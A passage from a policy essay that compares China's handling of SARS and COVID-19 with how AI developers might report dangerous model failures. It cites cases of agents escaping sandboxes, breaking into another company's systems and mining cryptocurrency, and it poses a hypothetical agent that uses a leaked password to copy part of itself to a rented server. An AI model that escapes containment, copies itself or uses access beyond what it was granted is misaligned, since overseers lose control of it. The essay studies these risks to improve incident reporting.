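Competition may also discourage reporting. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). A company that delays a release to investigate a strange result may lose customers to one that does not. Managers may also fear punishment. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting off the internet and hauling in those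 responsible. This is a journalist's scenario, not stated policy, but a manager who believed it would have good reason to fix a fault quietly.

However, a fault that a company hides may reappear after release, in front of millions of users, and the company could not then blame another city or an unclear chain of command. The company therefore has a strong reason to repair the model, but a much weaker one to tell a regulator about the repair.

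### Early evidence is ambiguous

In early January 2020, officials in Wuhan could attribute a few dozen pneumonia cases to infection at a market. Swaine quotes Wang Guangfa, one of the national experts, as saying afterwards that "collectives", not individuals, had made the judgement about the epidemic. A group that must agree before it raises an alarm will usually wait for better evidence.

Results from AI tests are at least as hard to interpret. If an agent breaks a rule in a few runs, the cause may be a lasting tendency in the model, a badly written instruction or a mistake in the test environment. Several laboratories identified the new coronavirus within days by sequencing its genome, but there is no comparable procedure for establishing why a model behaved as it did.

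AI developers have one advantage over epidemiologists, because they can repeat a test thousands of times and change one condition at a time. A company that wants to know how serious a result is can often find out within weeks, but repeated testing also gives it a respectable reason to postpone a report.

### Secrecy blocks warnings to others at risk

In 2003 the secrecy rules stopped Guangdong's health officials from warning Hong Kong, and hospitals in Beijing were unprepared for the disease. AI developers face similar barriers. Commercial secrecy discourages a company from describing an unreleased model to its rivals, and the rules on software vulnerabilities may stop the company from sharing unpublished details abroad. A warning could matter a great deal because companies use similar training methods and often build on one another's published models, so a fault in one model may exist in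 several.

The barrier to disclosure is lower than it was for SARS, since Chinese laboratories publish research on misbehaving agents. Thorbecke points to a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". But other developers cannot learn from a general warning which model failed or how to reproduce the problem.

### Outside signals force disclosure

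Yang credits the discovery of cases outside Wuhan and Beijing, such as those in Shenzhen and Thailand, with correcting the official view of the COVID-19 outbreak. In 2003, Jiang Yanyong's letter and the WHO's public doubts had a similar effect.

Outsiders can expose AI failures too. In August 2026, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 bypassed a British AI Security Institute sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during tests, according to The Straits Times. Thorbecke attributes the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Moonshot could not have hidden this result, because its own staff had not run the test. However, outsiders can only test models they have, which excludes any model still in training.

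### Where an AI company differs from a city

A report about a dangerous model passes through fewer levels than a report about a patient. Although China has many models, a few large companies do most of its most advanced work, and a senior executive at one of them can probably contact a national ministry directly. The regulator is also stronger, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can give a company orders, whereas the China CDC could only advise. But direct access helps only if companies use it, and Alibaba Cloud did not promptly tell the ministry about the Log4j flaw.

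Companies also lack a city government's powers. Wuhan's leaders had authority over the police, the hospitals and the local CDC, so they controlled nearly everyone who knew about the outbreak. A company can dismiss an engineer but cannot send the police to her home, and she may find work with a competitor.

Local governments still play a part, though. An ordinary company sends its incident reports to the provincial cyberspace office, and a successful AI industry brings a city growth and prestige. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes Wuhan as an alternative springboard to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. A city with such hopes could have the same reasons to play down a failure at one of its AI institutes as it had to play down a disease.

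Officials in Wuhan could conceal the outbreak for only weeks because the virus kept spreading. A model that misbehaves on a company's own servers does not spread harm in this way. Its developers may fix the problem without reporting it and face no consequences, or they may hide it for years while it remains in the system.

This difference disappears if an agent escapes. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Hugging Face ran its own investigation, using a Chinese open-weight model because more tightly restricted American ones had proved less useful. An escaped Chinese agent could leave evidence on a foreign company's computers, much as the traveller from Wuhan brought evidence to a laboratory in Bangkok.

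Published model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, give outsiders what they lacked in both outbreaks, evidence that officials cannot withdraw. In January 2020 China's National Health Commission could order laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples of the virus, but no government can recall weights that people around the world have downloaded. A developer that finds a dangerous fault after publication cannot recall them either.

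The last large difference is that China's leaders already talk about the danger. In June 2026 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The following month, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The CAC has included loss-of-control scenarios in its safety frameworks since 2024. Joint guidelines it issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents and require developers to get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour.

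These statements give a cautious manager official language for raising a concern. They also make it riskier to admit a failure, because a company that has lost control of a model has failed to do what Xi asked. Some official warnings place the danger abroad. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about the threat advanced American models posed to China's infrastructure. That month Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that American companies were debating. The health exercises of 2019 had a similar weakness, because they rehearsed infections arriving from abroad.

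### A worrying test before the 2027 Party Congress

The next Party Congress is due in the autumn of 2027. A month before it opens, a hypothetical private company is testing an agent it hopes to release before the end of the year. In 4 of 500 test runs, the agent finds a password left in the test environment and uses it to copy files, including part of its own software, to a rented server. One engineer believes the model was evading control, while another believes it was looking for somewhere to save its work and blames the colleague who left the password there. They need six weeks to find out who is right.

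The engineer first has to report the result inside the company. She tells her team leader, who may tell the head of safety, who may tell the chief executive. Any of them can decide that four ambiguous runs are not worth passing on, just as senior hospital staff could stop a report of unexplained pneumonia.

If the chief executive hears of the failure, the company will probably postpone the release, since a public failure during the congress would be far worse than a late product. It would then have little reason to inform the CAC, because the immediate danger would be gone, nobody would have suffered a loss, and no reporting threshold would clearly apply. A report would also bring inspectors at the most sensitive time in five years. An executive with friends in a ministry might mention the episode informally, as a fault that engineers had already dealt with.

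Like the mines that dug less coal during the two sessions, the company could therefore become both safer and less likely to report failures. The risk would return once the meeting ended and the pressure to release resumed.

If an accurate account did reach Beijing, national officials would probably act quickly and privately. They might tell other large developers to run the same test, as the National Health Commission used a confidential teleconference on 14 January 2020 to tell every province to prepare.

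The public would almost certainly hear nothing before the congress. An engineer who described the test to friends on WeChat would be in a worse position than Li Wenliang, because her own colleagues would dispute her interpretation. Disclosure would most likely come months later, in a research paper that presents the problem together with a solution.

Telling another government would be harder still. Weeks before the congress, Chinese officials would have to tell Washington that a Chinese company might have lost control of a model, when the company's own engineers could not agree on the evidence. Thorbecke doubts that the new channel for AI incidents would convey much, since such hotlines work only after the event. China also declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line when an alleged Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Disclosure would be easier if the rented server were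 abroad and its owner noticed the files, because Beijing would then be confirming what foreigners already knew.

### The same result in a secret state program

Suppose a military laboratory gets this result from an agent it has built on a Chinese company's published model. Its director has no product to launch and answers to a single chain of command, so the news might move up the first one or two levels faster than it would in the company. But it would then reach the official who sponsored the program, who would have to admit a failure just as the congress was deciding who rises in the Party and who retires. That official could easily ask for more tests instead.

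Civilian regulators would probably not learn of the failure, and neither would the company whose model the laboratory had adapted, even though its customers might be using a version with the same fault. In 2003 Jiang Yanyong could at least telephone colleagues at another army hospital. Far fewer people would know about a secret model, and anyone who spoke would risk prosecution for revealing state secrets.

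A state program would have a stronger reason than a company to warn a foreign government if a military AI agent got into that country's networks, because the country might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Chinese leaders could then decide that an embarrassing warning was safer than saying nothing. They would be much less likely to disclose a failure during a test that stayed inside the laboratory.

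The following estimates are judgements based on the outbreak record and on the present rules, and nobody has measured them:

| Who would have an accurate account before the congress closed? | Private company | Secret state program |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the company or laboratory | Probably | Probably |
| National civilian regulators | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| Other Chinese developers | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
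| The Chinese public | Very unlikely | Almost certainly not |
| Other governments, if nothing had left the laboratory | Very unlikely | Almost certainly not |
| Other governments, if the agent had reached a computer abroad | Possible | Possible, mainly to prevent retaliation |

The congress explains only part of this, just as the meetings explained only part of the delays in 2003 and 2020. Most of the entries would be the same in a month without a congress.

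### How American laboratories behave

American companies also have reasons to keep quiet, so parts of the problem are not specifically Chinese. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic first disclosed this publicly in a risk report on 14 August 2026, about four months after the gap closed.

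The same report contained other awkward admissions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some of them, including an instance of agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic chose what to include, so outsiders cannot tell from its report alone what it left out.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, has been able to check some of this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing.

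Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public had therefore received a more reassuring picture than the company's own documents supported, as had happened in Wuhan. But in Anthropic's case, outsiders read the internal version and published their criticism of it.

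Anthropic was more restrictive a few weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the cuts, and did so. Much of the removed evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

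A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows the same uncertainty. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This suggests that even a well-staffed laboratory in a country with a free press can struggle to interpret ambiguous evidence.

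American companies reported their recent cryptography discoveries to their own government first. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention informing any other government.

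A Chinese company that followed its country's vulnerability rules would have acted much the same way, and for the same good reason, because a full account would help attackers. The episode is weaker evidence about how American companies would report a dangerous failure of their own. The weaknesses lie in mathematics that others had relied on for years, so neither company had to admit a mistake. Both companies also withheld the dates, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

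Reluctance, ambiguous evidence and a preference for telling the government first are therefore common to both countries. China differs more in how it treats people who speak without permission. Thorbecke mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned publicly that developers believed the technology could "kill us all" within a decade. A Chinese researcher who did the same would have to consider the laws on false information and what happened to Li Wenliang.

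Independent scrutiny also differs between Chinese and American companies, partly because evaluators do not have the same access to both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies used internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese company did. A Chinese company might reasonably hesitate to open its systems to an American evaluator. China's standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

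The American evidence is also limited. Much of it comes from Anthropic, which may be unusually willing to publish criticism of itself, and METR saw the internal documents only because the company agreed.

### Measures that would help

China could protect people who report suspected AI dangers, as its health laws protect people who report suspected outbreaks. An engineer or company that told the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about a suspected danger would then not be liable if it proved to be a false alarm. To fix the weakness that stopped warnings between provinces in 2003, the protection would have to go further than the health laws and also cover messages to other developers whose models might share the fault.

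Protection would achieve more alongside a clear reporting threshold. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did. China's cybersecurity thresholds do not cover a dangerous test that harmed nobody. A better threshold would describe something anyone can observe, such as a model copying itself to a computer its testers had not given it access to. In the scenario above, the company would then have to report after the first of the four runs, without deciding what the model was trying to do. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggest that a vaguer threshold would leave the company and its regulator arguing over whether it had been met.

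Such a rule would produce many false alarms, and the reports could strain an AI regulator the way the extra pneumonia cases strained laboratories in 2013. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to examine the reports and a way to close most of them without penalising anyone.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the skill. They would be more useful if they reported directly to Beijing, rather than through the company that pays them, and if they could say publicly that they had seen evidence they could not describe. METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's cuts, so readers knew that the published account was incomplete even though they could not see the missing evidence.

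*Incident reporting* proposes a joint Chinese and American system in which reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and developers from both countries would review them together. National AI safety institutes would pass the information on. China's would be the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) regard its creation as pivotal for the country's governance of advanced AI. Thorbecke also wants companies and researchers to exchange information directly, because regulators may not keep up with the technology.

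A voluntary system leaves the decision to the people whom reporting could hurt, so it would probably bring in reports of minor problems long before serious ones. Minor reports could still establish whom to call and how to describe a failure. The two countries do not yet share a vocabulary. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, argues that many in the West underestimate Chinese work on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

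Chinese and American experts are working on this problem in unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes their continuing discussions, on subjects from loss of control to clarifying terms. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount a trip to China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control with their counterparts. China would also need to amend or clarify its vulnerability rules so that a company could share a dangerous test result abroad without breaking the law.

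Drexel and Kelley would rely less on Chinese cooperation. In their interview, Drexel proposed that other countries restrict China's access to the most dangerous capabilities and monitor dangerous work in Chinese AI laboratories, as they already monitor some of China's biological, nuclear and space activities. Monitoring does not require anyone in China to take a risk. But it is much better at finding a large data centre than four strange runs in a test, and laboratories that expect foreign surveillance may become more secretive.

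### Evidence that would change the forecast

The forecast would be more hopeful if a Chinese company reported a serious failure of its own before outsiders noticed it, and was not punished. It would be less hopeful if a company were heavily fined after reporting a small fault, or if an engineer were detained for a warning made in good faith. It would also help to know whether Alibaba told a regulator about its cryptocurrency-mining agent before describing it in a paper. If it did, upward reporting may already work better than the rules require.

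New rules could affect reporting as much as new incidents. The general AI law or the safety standards now in preparation might require developers to report dangerous test results by a deadline and protect those who raise false alarms. If they do, national regulators would be much more likely to hear about the result in the scenario, though the public might not be.

Another thing to watch is whether leading Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights. If they stopped, foreign researchers would lose their best independent way to check the models, and the comparison with the outbreaks would become more worrying.

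Researchers could use the congress as a rough test by counting the failures that Chinese laboratories and regulators disclose in the months before and after it, and comparing those counts with the same months in 2026 and 2028. A drop in disclosures before the congress, followed by a burst of reports about older failures, would suggest that developers had been holding reports back. Researchers would need to check when each failure occurred, because a company that suspends risky tests for the congress will also have fewer failures to disclose.
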